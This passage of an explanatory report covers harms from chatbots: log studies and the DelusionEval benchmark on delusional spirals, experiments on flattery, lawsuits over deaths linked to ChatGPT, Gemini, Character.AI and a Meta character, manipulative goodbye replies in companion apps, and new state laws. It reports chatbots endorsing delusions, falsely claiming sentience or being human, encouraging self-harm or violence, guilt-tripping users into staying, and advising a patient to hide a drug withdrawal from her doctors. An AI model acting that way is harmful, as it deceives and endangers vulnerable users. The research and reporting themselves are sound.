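To check the results, the researchers judged 560 messages themselves, with three people reading each. Gemini agreed with the majority 77.9% of the time. Its kappa was 0.566, close to the 0.613 among the human readers, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Gemini tended to find too many matches. Among the 280 messages drawn at random, it found 49 and the human majority found 25, so some of the rates below are probably too high. Agreement was very good on claims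 of sentience and poor on claims of grand significance.

| Content of the message | Sender | Average share of the sender's messages | Messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise or endorsement of the user's views | Chatbot | 65.0% | 134,628 |
| Awakening, consciousness and similar themes | Chatbot | 41.7% | 84,430 |
| Grand significance of the user or their ideas | Chatbot | 37.5% | 75,450 |
| Endorsement of a delusion | Chatbot | 29.4% | 59,822 |
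| Claim or hint that the chatbot is sentient | Chatbot | 21.2% | 50,613 |
| Delusional belief | User | 15.5% | 27,677 |

Each percentage is the average of the 19 participants' individual rates, so every person counts equally, even though one supplied 121,415 messages, almost a third of the data.

Two researchers also read every user message that Gemini had flagged as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages flagged as suicidal and 82 of the 133 flagged as violent. Within three messages of a suicidal one, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%. After violent messages, it discouraged violence in only 16.7% of cases. The paper gives two figures for how often it encouraged violence, 33.3% and 17%. These rates are based on very few people. Only three of the 19 users sent five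 or more suicidal messages, and only two sent five or more violent ones.

Moore and colleagues then measured how much longer conversations continued after certain kinds of messages, compared with other messages at the same relative position in a conversation. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. After the chatbot claimed or implied sentience, it was more than 50% longer. When a user expressed romantic interest, the odds that the chatbot would claim or imply sentience within three messages were 3.9 times as high as usual.

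Affection and talk of consciousness may keep people chatting. But people who are already absorbed are likely both to write that way and to chat longer, and the comparison can't distinguish between these two explanations.

The participants volunteered because they believed a chatbot had harmed them, and the researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusions, so the percentages can't show how common spirals are among users. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is a different measure. The study also has no comparison group. If chatbots praise healthy users in 65% of messages too, praise alone can't explain why these 19 people came to harm. Without medical records, nobody can tell which of them were already ill.

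### Testing newer models on the same conversations

Most of those logs came from a model that OpenAI has since replaced. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, August 2026) tests whether newer models behave better, using 589 passages of up to 20 messages from the logs of 18 of the participants. The model under test receives the real transcript up to one of the user's messages, including the original chatbot's replies, and writes its own next reply. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 then checks that reply for a particular behaviour from a list of 16. The test returns to the real transcript for the user's next message, so the model never builds on its own earlier replies.

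The researchers tested 16 models, all from spring 2026 or earlier: six OpenAI GPT models, four Google Gemini models, three Anthropic Claude models, two Alibaba Qwen models and xAI's Grok 4.20. The table covers eight of the models and four of the behaviours, and gives the share of each model's replies that showed each behaviour.

| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Claimed or implied sentience | Encouraged or assisted violence | Discouraged self-harm |
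|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original replies | 85.4% | 81.1% | 14.6% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 45.4% | 9.3% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 0.7% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 6.0% | 47.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9% | 24.2% | 2.8% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8% | 56.3% | 13.2% | 25.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 4.6% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0% | 10.9% | 1.8% | 5.7% |
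| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 14.9% | 37.4% |

The original replies are a misleading baseline because the researchers chose these passages for the chatbot's bad behavior, so almost any new reply would look better. GPT-4o wrote most of the originals, yet it endorsed delusions far less often when it answered the same messages again. The fairer comparison is between GPT-4o's new replies and GPT-5.4's, and the drop from 36.7% to 1.2% is still very large.

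This test used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, five months before the update that OpenAI withdrew. Restoring an earlier version therefore removed the worst of the flattery but did not give users a model that reliably questioned delusions.

Newer and larger models did not always do better. GPT-4 Turbo, which is older than GPT-4o, endorsed delusions in 18.5% of replies. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, endorsed them in 9.0% but discouraged self-harm in only 5.7%.

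Longer conversations made the results worse, as OpenAI had found with its own safeguards. When Moore and colleagues added another 350 messages of the real conversation before each passage, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm 41.1% of the time, up from 30.0%. The main scores may therefore understate the risk in months of daily use, particularly since the test leaves out consumer chatbots' memory features. But they may also overstate it, because each model continues a conversation that another chatbot has already led astray, and might never have let it go so far itself.

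One of the Qwen models writes out its reasoning before it replies, which may help explain why some safeguards fail. The model frequently treated the conversation as creative writing or role-play, where claiming to be alive would break no rule. Some users do want a story, but the person who had been writing a screenplay fell in love with one of the characters. A reply that is harmless as fiction can confirm a delusion in a reader who takes it literally.

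### Experiments on flattery

Myra Cheng and colleagues studied how flattery from chatbots affects people, in a paper they circulated in 2025 and published in *Science* in March 2026. In the 2025 version, they found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. They also ran two experiments in which they randomly assigned 1,604 people to a flattering chatbot or a franker one. Those who received flattering replies about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those replies as better and trusted the chatbot more, which helps to explain why OpenAI's trial users liked the April update.

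In 2025, Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues trained five language models to write more warmly, and the models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. The warmer versions were also more likely to agree with a false belief, especially when the user sounded sad. This is worrying because a person in distress may most need an accurate answer.

These experiments support two parts of the spiral, that agreement makes people more certain and that people return to the chatbot that agrees with them. They don't show that the same process can lead someone from an odd idea into psychosis, which is a much larger claim. None of them produced a delusion, and no ethics committee would approve an experiment designed to produce one.

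### When the delusion involves other people

Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Old Greenwich, Connecticut, in August 2025. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that he had a history of mental illness and had talked to ChatGPT for months about people he believed were watching him. He had posted videos of many of these conversations online.

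Adams's estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December, alleging that ChatGPT confirmed Soelberg's belief in a conspiracy, supported his suspicion that a printer in the house was monitoring him, and agreed that his mother had tried to poison him through his car's vents. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said that it would review the filings and was continuing to train ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support. The conversations that Soelberg made public contain no discussion of killing his mother, and her estate says that OpenAI has declined to hand over the complete record.

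Soelberg's estate filed a separate case later that month. Both cases concern the same chats, which discussed Adams, but she took no part in them and could not correct what was said about her. OpenAI could hardly rely on its terms of use against her, as it has against the Raines. But courts often find that a deliberate killing breaks the causal link to anyone else's earlier conduct, so her estate will probably have to show that OpenAI could have foreseen violence of this kind.

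*Gavalas v. Google* involves a threat to strangers. Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, died by suicide on October 2, 2025. His father, Joel, sued Google in federal court in California on March 4, 2026. According to AI Law Wiki's *News Gavalas v Google Gemini Wrongful Death 2026*, the complaint alleges that the trouble began in August 2025, when Jonathan upgraded to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The father alleges that Gemini convinced his son that it was a conscious superintelligence, that the two were in love and that he had been chosen to lead a war to free it. ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man’s death by suicide and ‘mass casualty' attempt* adds that the chatbot allegedly described the father, Joel, as a foreign intelligence asset. If so, it made the person best placed to help Jonathan seem like an enemy. O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press that the lawsuit also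 alleges Gemini sent Jonathan to an area near Miami International Airport to cause a "catastrophic accident" that would leave no witnesses or records. No such accident happened, so people near the airport were put at risk but not harmed. The father says that Gemini then urged his son to take his own life.

In Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*, Google responds that Gemini made clear many times that it was an AI and referred Jonathan to a crisis line. The company also said it designs Gemini not to encourage violence or suggest self-harm. The referrals may matter a good deal in court. The reminders that Gemini was an AI are weaker evidence, because Jonathan allegedly believed it was a conscious AI held captive, and the reminders would not have contradicted that belief.

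In DelusionEval, Gemini 2.5 Pro endorsed delusions in 59.8% of its replies and encouraged or assisted violence in 13.2%. The model was continuing other people's conversations outside the full Gemini app, so we can't tell from these replies what Jonathan read. They do make it harder to argue that the model would never write what the lawsuit alleges. Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) reported that the growing number of such lawsuits could pressure Congress to set federal safety standards.

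### Is "AI psychosis" a new illness?

Journalists often call these cases "AI psychosis". Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality that can involve delusions, hallucinations and disordered thinking. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use chatbots, notes that the phrase is not an established diagnosis and that the evidence so far cannot show that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

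One view is that these people had a familiar illness with a new theme. Delusions have long involved the technology of the day. In 1919 the psychoanalyst Viktor Tausk described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" controlled them, in one case through invisible wires attached to the bed. Someone who falls ill today may talk about ChatGPT for the same reason. Heavy chatbot use could even be a symptom, since mania can cause sleepless nights, racing ideas and an urge to write them down. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a case report, the clinicians considered the chatbot one of several factors that had affected the patient's behaviour, treatment and mental state, but not the primary cause.

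The opposing view is that a chatbot differs from earlier technology because it answers. Tausk's patients had to construct the machine in their own minds, whereas a chatbot can supply new details and argue against the user's doubts. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, a review that proposes a "delusional feedback loop", cites 36 cases from media reports in which people deteriorated after less than two days to several months of use. Some people who became ill had no known history of psychosis. In 2025, Joseph Pierre and colleagues described one such woman who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. But she had also gone without sleep and was taking prescription stimulants, both of which can contribute to psychosis.

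To get a broader sample than press reports or single cases, Søren Dinesen Østergaard and colleagues examined the records of 53,974 patients who had contact with psychiatric services in central Denmark between September 2022 and June 2025. They searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 variant spellings, and found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read the notes independently and then agreed that the notes about 38 patients were compatible with harm from a chatbot. Delusions were the most common problem, affecting 11 people, followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six and eating disorders in five. The notes also described 32 patients using chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as to ease loneliness or understand their symptoms.

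The 38 patients are fewer than one in a thousand, but this figure does not measure how often chatbots cause harm. Staff did not routinely ask about chatbots, so the search could have missed many cases. It could also have counted some in which the chatbot did nothing wrong, because the researchers included patients whose delusions were only about a chatbot. These are the cases that the "new theme" view predicts.

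Fortune (2026) reported the study as a warning that chatbots are "designed to target those most vulnerable". Aarhus University's *New research* is more careful. It states that the study does not document a direct causal relationship, and quotes Østergaard as saying that chatbots' tendency to validate users appears to contribute significantly to consolidating delusions.

That middle position fits the evidence best. The logs and experiments are good evidence that a sycophantic chatbot can strengthen a delusion that has begun to form, but much weaker evidence that it can make a healthy person psychotic. Researchers could test the stronger claim by comparing rates of first-episode psychosis among otherwise similar people who use chatbots heavily, lightly or not at all. They could also follow patients who stop using a chatbot while their other treatment stays the same, to see whether their delusions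 fade sooner.

Doctors needn't wait for those results. Østergaard advises people with severe mental illness, such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, to be cautious with chatbots. The case report suggests that doctors ask patients which chatbots they use, how often and for what, and discuss limiting access during an acute episode.

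## Companion chatbots and emotional dependence

In the logs of delusional spirals, conversations ran longer once they became romantic, and some companies offer that kind of relationship as their product. A companion chatbot is one designed or used mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support. Its particular danger is emotional reliance, an attachment that displaces a person's relationships or obligations, or harms their wellbeing. The best-documented case is Character.AI, the subject of the first American lawsuit to blame an AI company for a user's suicide.

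### How Character.AI works

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded Character Technologies in 2021, after Google, their employer, declined to release a chatbot they had built there. Their app, Character.AI, lets people chat with characters such as a film hero, a celebrity or an invented therapist. Anyone can create a character by typing a name, a description and some notes on how it should talk, and can share it with other users. People can also write a persona for themselves, such as a prince, so that the character addresses them that way.

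A character is mostly a set of instructions written by its creator. These notes go into the context before the conversation, where an airline's chatbot would have its booking rules, and the company's language model writes the replies. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) summarises allegations that characters depend mainly on the company's programming and training data, and less on the creator's notes. If so, the company can't easily attribute a harmful reply to another user, as a social network might do with a post.

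### What Megan Garcia alleges

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, started using Character.AI in April 2023 and died by suicide on February 28, 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google that October.

She alleges that he became addicted to the app within a couple of months. He talked mostly to characters based on *Game of Thrones*, especially Daenerys Targaryen. He withdrew to his bedroom, quit the school basketball team and wrote in his journal that he couldn't go a day without the Daenerys character. A therapist, who didn't know about Character.AI, diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media. His parents took his phone away on February 23. Five days later he found it and told the character that he would come home to her. When he asked what would happen if he could come home right then, the character urged him to, and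 he died soon afterwards.

A filter that checked each message separately would not have flagged Sewell's promise to "come home". Garcia (2025), in *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, told a Senate subcommittee that Sewell had confided suicidal thoughts to the chatbot and that it never told him to talk to a human. She also said the company had not let her read his final messages because it claimed them as trade secrets.

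Character Technologies said in October 2024 that Sewell had rewritten some of the characters' replies, including the most sexually graphic ones. In court it argued that the US First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the whole case. Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app. However, Google had supplied computing services, and in August 2024 it made a $2.7 billion deal to license the company's technology and rehire both founders.

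### The ruling of May 2025

Judge Anne Conway let almost all of the lawsuit proceed, including claims of negligence, deceptive trade practices and a defective product. She dismissed Garcia's claim that the defendants had intentionally caused her emotional distress. Like any refusal to dismiss a case, her ruling did not establish that the chatbot caused Sewell's death.

The company had compared its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects. Conway agreed that it could defend its users' right to receive speech, but wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". She reasoned that speech expresses ideas, and that the company hadn't explained how words strung together by a language model do that. She drew on an opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether any human makes an expressive choice when a platform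 leaves its decisions to an AI.

Free-speech advocates objected strongly to the ruling. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page by the civil liberties group FIRE, calls the judge's analysis "cursory", and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that the ruling was wrong. The Center for Democracy & Technology and Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025) supported an immediate appeal. Their concern is understandable, because people ask chatbots about politics, religion and medicine, and a government could dictate the answers if they had no free-speech protection. But protection wouldn't necessarily have ended Garcia's case, since courts award damages for some kinds of speech, such as defamation and fraud.

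Conway also held that the app was a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. A chatbot's declaration of love is hard to classify this way, because the words are expression but the company built a system that could be expected to produce them. The families suing OpenAI face the same dispute in California, where a Florida judge's ruling isn't binding.

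No jury will decide what caused Sewell's death unless the case reopens. A court filing on January 7, 2026 showed that Garcia had settled with the company, its founders and Google. They had also settled four other cases (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The terms are secret, and the filings contain no admission of liability (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave both sides 90 days to finalise the deal or ask to reopen the case (JURIST, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*). The settlement also left the speech question for another court to decide.

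### Character.AI's limits on minors

In December 2024, Character.AI introduced a separate model for teenagers, clearer notices that characters were not real people, and a reminder after an hour of continuous use. On October 29, 2025, it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by November 25. SiliconANGLE (2025) put the number affected at about 10% of 20 million users, or two million people. The company said it was responding partly to questions about how such chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". It thus conceded that a chatbot with no sexual or violent content could still be bad for them.

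The company phased in the ban with a two-hour daily limit that shrank over the following weeks, according to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*. Teenagers could still make videos and stories with characters, and read their old chats.

The company combined its own age-estimating model with outside tools such as Persona, an identity-checking service, to find the teenagers. One signal was the type of character a person chose to talk to, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*. Estimating age this way means most people don't have to show an identity document, but it may mistake an adult who likes cartoon heroes for a child. Asking everyone for documents would be more accurate, but would attach legal names to some very private conversations. ChatGPT's age prediction involves the same trade-off.

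Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported that child-safety advocates praised the ban, but that it raised questions about age checks and wider harms from chatbots. Nolan reported that lawyers for the families worried that suddenly losing the chatbot could distress teenagers who had already become dependent on it. A gradual limit addresses part of that concern, but a few weeks is a short time for a 14-year-old to end what they may regard as a relationship.

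Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, citing high costs and potential liabilities from litigation. It said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that a company called Smirks and Pangs had won the auction for the app with a bid of over $32 million. The court was due to consider the sale on December 7 and 8. Under the deal, adults' accounts and chat histories pass to the buyer, but those of under-18s do not. Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that a draft contract for bidders included none of the nine conditions that 39 states and the District of Columbia had set for users' data. The company says the buyer wants to run the app and is not a data broker, but people who told a character about their marriage or depression did not choose the firm that will hold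 those messages.

### A man who went to meet a chatbot

Age limits would not have helped Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef from New Jersey. Dupré's *Man Falls in Love With an AI Chatbot* reports that he had struggled cognitively since a stroke at 68. In 2025 he began chatting on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a character Meta itself had created. Reuters' *Love, lies, and AI* (2025) reported that during their romantic chats the chatbot repeatedly told him it was real, invited him to its apartment in New York and gave him an address.

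He set out in the dark with a suitcase to catch a train, fell, and died of his injuries three days later. His daughter, Julie, said she could understand a chatbot trying to hold a user's attention, perhaps to sell something. "But for a bot to say 'Come visit me' is insane," she said, as quoted in The Decoder's *Meta's human-like chatbot personas can mislead users and result in real-world harm*. According to MWN Lifestyle, Meta declined to comment on the death and said only that Billie was not Kendall Jenner, the celebrity who had promoted an earlier version of the character.

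The cause is clearer here than in the suicide cases. Wongbandue would have had no reason to make that journey without the invitation, although his fall was an accident that could have happened on another trip. The chat had opened with a notice that AI generated the messages, but it soon scrolled off the screen. A healthy adult might have remembered the notice, or wondered why a stranger was so keen to meet, but Wongbandue's stroke had damaged the judgement he needed to do so.

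### What makes people attached

Several features can produce this kind of attachment, and each calls for a different remedy.

A chatbot answers within seconds, even at three in the morning, whereas friends sleep, get bored and have problems of their own. This availability can comfort someone who is awake and frightened, but it also removes the pauses in which a person might ring a friend or go to bed. Garcia cited public reports that Character.AI's users spent an average of more than two hours a day with its characters. JCOTS adds that unpredictable replies can work like rewards in a game, since the next message may be better than the last.

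When a chatbot says it loves its users, it gives them a reason to return. The model writes this because its training data is full of love stories and the notes describing its character may call for romance. People tend to return affection, and some feel they owe the chatbot loyalty. The Daenerys character allegedly asked Sewell to stay faithful and ignore other women, which could make even friendship with real girls seem disloyal. People can also become attached without looking for romance. In one six-month study that JCOTS describes, people who had started with practical tasks gradually moved to more intimate conversations, and some became dependent or isolated.

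Some chatbots claim to be human. This differs from the claims of sentience in delusional spirals, where the user usually knows the chatbot is software but comes to think it is conscious. Garcia alleges that many Character.AI characters insisted they were real people when asked. A model told to play a queen will tend to answer as the queen, so a character may claim to be human only because the model is keeping to its role. The claim can still affect the user as a lie would. Developers could reduce the problem by training models to drop the role whenever someone sincerely asks, though the model would have to infer who is sincere.

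Sexual role-play can harm children even when they know the character is artificial. Garcia called the messages her son received sexual abuse, and said an adult who sent them would be in prison. With a chatbot there is no human sender to prosecute, so protection depends on the company's rules and filters. In August 2025 Reuters revealed that Meta's internal standards had allowed its chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine, said the passages were mistaken and removed them.

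Some chatbots respond to a goodbye by discouraging the user from leaving. In 2025, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues collected replies to 1,200 goodbyes on six popular companion apps. Roughly four in ten replies used emotional tactics to keep the conversation going, such as making the user feel guilty, hinting at a secret the chatbot was about to share, or describing it holding the user back by the arm. One of the six apps, designed for wellbeing, never did this, so the practice is avoidable.

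The team then tested such replies on 3,300 American adults. People sent up to 14 times as many further messages after the most effective replies as after a plain farewell. They stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment, and the pushier replies made them more inclined to quit the app. A company that counts only messages would judge the replies a success. The experiments measured a few extra minutes of chat, though, and did not show that anyone became dependent.

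### Do companions make people lonelier?

404 Media's "Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions" (November 2026) reported on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, although about 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship.

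Estimates of companion chatbot use depend heavily on what the survey asks. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, found in 2025 that 72% of American teenagers had tried AI companions. But only one in three had used them for social interaction and relationships, according to K-12 Dive.

The link Gallup found between companion use and loneliness does not show which causes the other. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 young people are lonely, and that half of them try a companion, as do a quarter of the other 800. Then 100 of the 300 users are lonely, or a third, compared with 100 of the 700 non-users, or a seventh. Users are more than twice as likely to be lonely, even though the chatbot has no effect on anyone in this example. Something else, such as moving to a new town, could also make a person both lonelier and more likely to try a companion.

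Random assignment deals with this problem because chance decides who gets which chatbot. In 2025, researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks. Some typed, some spoke to a neutral voice, and some spoke to a more expressive one. Within each group, some talked about personal matters, some about impersonal ones, and the rest about anything they liked.

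Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones did but tended to make them less dependent, so the results did not support a simple rule against intimacy. At first the voices seemed better than text at limiting loneliness and dependence, but that advantage faded among heavy users. Across all the groups, people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. That was the most worrying pattern, but the researchers had not assigned people to long or short use, so, like Gallup's link, it doesn't show that heavier use caused these problems. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one for a month is better or worse than going without.

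In a 2026 trial, Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues asked almost 300 first-year university students to spend two weeks exchanging daily messages with a chatbot, exchanging daily messages with a randomly chosen fellow student, or writing a short journal. Messaging another student reduced loneliness, but messaging the chatbot did no better than the journal, even though the chatbot was designed to be supportive, friendly and attentive. In trials with 3,532 people, published in December 2025, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues varied how strongly a model's replies encouraged a relationship with the user. A month of conversations produced signs of attachment but no clear benefit to participants' emotional and social health.

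Other studies have found benefits. Before his work on goodbyes, Julian De Freitas and other colleagues found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, at least soon after the conversation. This finding and the findings of harm can both be true if a chat eases someone's loneliness for an evening without giving them a friend. JCOTS describes a study of chatbots built to treat mental health conditions. Depression and anxiety had improved after two months, but the benefit was negligible by the third. Common Sense Media says Character.AI may help with loneliness but cautions that the evidence is shaky.

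Companion chatbots may also be a poor choice in a mental health crisis, even though people turn to them for emotional support. In a study that JCOTS cites, general-purpose chatbots responded appropriately to more than 80% of simulated or described adolescent mental health crises, compared with 22.2% for companion chatbots.

### California's law and the bills of 2026

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, was one of the first laws written for companion chatbots. It covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, but excludes customer-service bots and most characters in video games. A general chatbot can fall within the law if it works as a companion, as ChatGPT does for many people.

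If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must state clearly that it is AI. This rule addresses the deception in Wongbandue's case, though his chat had carried a notice. The free-speech objection is weak here, because courts often allow governments to require short factual disclosures. A more serious concern is that a notice may not help someone who loves the chatbot and already knows it is software.

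Operators must also have and publish a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and must refer users at risk to crisis services. From July 2027 they must report to the state each year how many referrals they made. Reports that leave out identifying details should help researchers. But a high number of referrals could mean either that many users are in danger or that the operator is good at noticing them.

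When the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must show a reminder at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that the user should take a break. It must also take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. A teenager who chats for two hours a day may never see the reminder. Because these duties depend on what the operator knows, they also give less protection to a child whose age the company never checks. A stricter duty would encourage companies to check everyone's age, with the privacy problems already described. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

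The state's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 243 in October 2025 but vetoed a stricter bill on children's use of chatbots, arguing that it could amount to a ban. Such a ban might also fail in court. In 2011 the US Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to children, on free-speech grounds. If chatbot output counts as speech, companies will rely on that decision.

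Other states followed in 2026. JCOTS found that more than 30 had introduced almost 100 chatbot bills, of which 16 had become law by the end of July. Ten of the new laws include provisions for minors. States focused on children partly because a White House order discourages them from passing burdensome AI laws but exempts child safety. *AI Agents Child Safety Sparks Laws and Lawsuits* (Mills, 2026) reported that California and New York both enacted further child-safety laws on AI in October.

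JCOTS recommends that Virginia regulate the design of chatbots rather than their content, and protect adults as well as minors from the most extreme harms. A rule against replies that make users feel guilty for saying goodbye would fit that approach, since it would apply to everyone and require no age check. But it would still restrict what a chatbot may write, so a company could challenge it under the First Amendment, and a court would have to answer the question that Judge Conway left open.

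## Wrong advice: medicines, symptoms and an airline refund

People who come to a chatbot for company may also ask it about their health. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, did both. She died in February 2026 after coming off her epilepsy medicine. In October her parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT had planned the withdrawal. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) notes that no court has tested the allegation that this contributed to her death.

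### What Wan's parents allege

Wan began using ChatGPT in 2023 and told it she saw it as a friend. Dupré (2026) reports in *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* that near-daily seizures had forced her to take leave from her job at Amazon, and that she mostly stayed at home for fear of having one in public. By 2025 she was averaging more than 1,500 messages a week with ChatGPT, in Chinese. When she asked whether she could lower the dose of a prescribed medicine without telling her doctor, ChatGPT approved and called this a common "self-initiated dosage adjustment". Several medical professionals told the *New York Times* they had never heard the term.

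In November 2025 Wan learned that Amazon was laying her off. *Föräldrar stämmer OpenAI* (Colliander, 2026) reports that her anti-seizure medicine, lamotrigine, had cut her seizures to a few a month. But she worried that it was affecting her speech just as she faced job interviews. The lawsuit alleges that in January ChatGPT drew up a plan for her to stop taking the medicine within weeks, and later sped the plan up. No doctor had recommended this, according to the complaint as reported in KIRO 7's *Seattle woman’s family sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT coached her off medication* (2026).

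Her doctors had a chance to intervene at an appointment in late January, but the family alleges that ChatGPT advised her not to mention the plan. She declined a blood test that would have revealed it, and ChatGPT praised her decision. Her epilepsy specialist, Nicholas Poolos, told the *New York Times* that it would have been malpractice for him to withdraw a medicine that was clearly working.

Within days Wan described confusion, gaps in her memory of time and episodes like her earlier seizures. ChatGPT told her that her brain was readjusting. The *New York Times* reviewed more than 270,000 messages and counted at least 158 occasions when Wan raised a concern, Teddy Rosenbluth reported in an article republished by The Straits Times as *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026). ChatGPT occasionally told her to talk to her doctors and trust them, but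 mostly did not, according to WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death* (2026).

The medical examiner attributed the death to sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, a diagnosis doctors use when they find no injury, drowning or other explanation. Frequent seizures raise the risk, and stopping anti-seizure medicine can trigger seizures, so changing it needs a doctor's supervision. Wan's blood contained about a fifth of the lowest therapeutic level of lamotrigine. That supports the family's account, though people who take their medicine as prescribed also die this way, and Wan still had some seizures on the full dose.

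Her parents must also show that she would not have stopped the medicine without ChatGPT. She had her own reasons for wanting to stop, and she might have tried anyway. But she kept asking whether her symptoms were dangerous, which suggests that a different answer could have changed her mind. Causation may be easier to prove here than in the suicide cases, because the messages record a specific plan, the symptoms that followed and the reassurance she got.

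OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking". It said the lawsuit concerns an older version of ChatGPT and that newer models are better at recognising emergencies. Wan used GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT the day after she died. If newer models are better, today's users face less risk, but that doesn't answer the allegation about what the older model told Wan.

### Is giving advice practising medicine?

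The parents allege negligence, a defective product, failure to warn and wrongful death. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* highlights a less familiar claim, that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence. The parents' lawyer argues that it diagnosed Wan, wrote her a plan and adjusted it when she had seizures. In a separate case over legal advice, OpenAI has argued that ChatGPT cannot practise law because it is not a lawyer, and the company could make a similar argument about medicine.

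In Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance*, the law professor Robin Feldman describes the question as whether a chatbot is more like a library that holds information or an adviser who takes part in a decision. The allegations in Wan's case put ChatGPT much closer to an adviser, because a library book on epilepsy can't revise its recommendations when the reader has a bad night.

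Feldman expects courts to weigh an alleged defect against what fixing it would do to the product. Wan's parents point out that OpenAI's rules firmly prohibit reproducing copyrighted text, while the limit on medical advice is only a default that a user can talk the model out of. A firm ban on all medical advice would be a poor fix, since it would also stop ChatGPT from explaining a blood test or telling someone with chest pain to call an ambulance. A narrower rule against helping users plan how to stop a prescribed medicine without the prescriber's involvement would deprive them of much less.

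Another lawsuit, over the death of Sam Nelson, alleges that GPT-4o gave him personalised suggestions about taking drugs (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*). OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). The eight states that sued OpenAI in October also allege that ChatGPT has given dangerous medical advice.

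### How well AI diagnoses on its own

AI systems now beat doctors on difficult diagnoses, so these cases don't show that they know little medicine. "Building Medical Superintelligence" (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study the company published in *Science*, in which its system, MAI-DxO, and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

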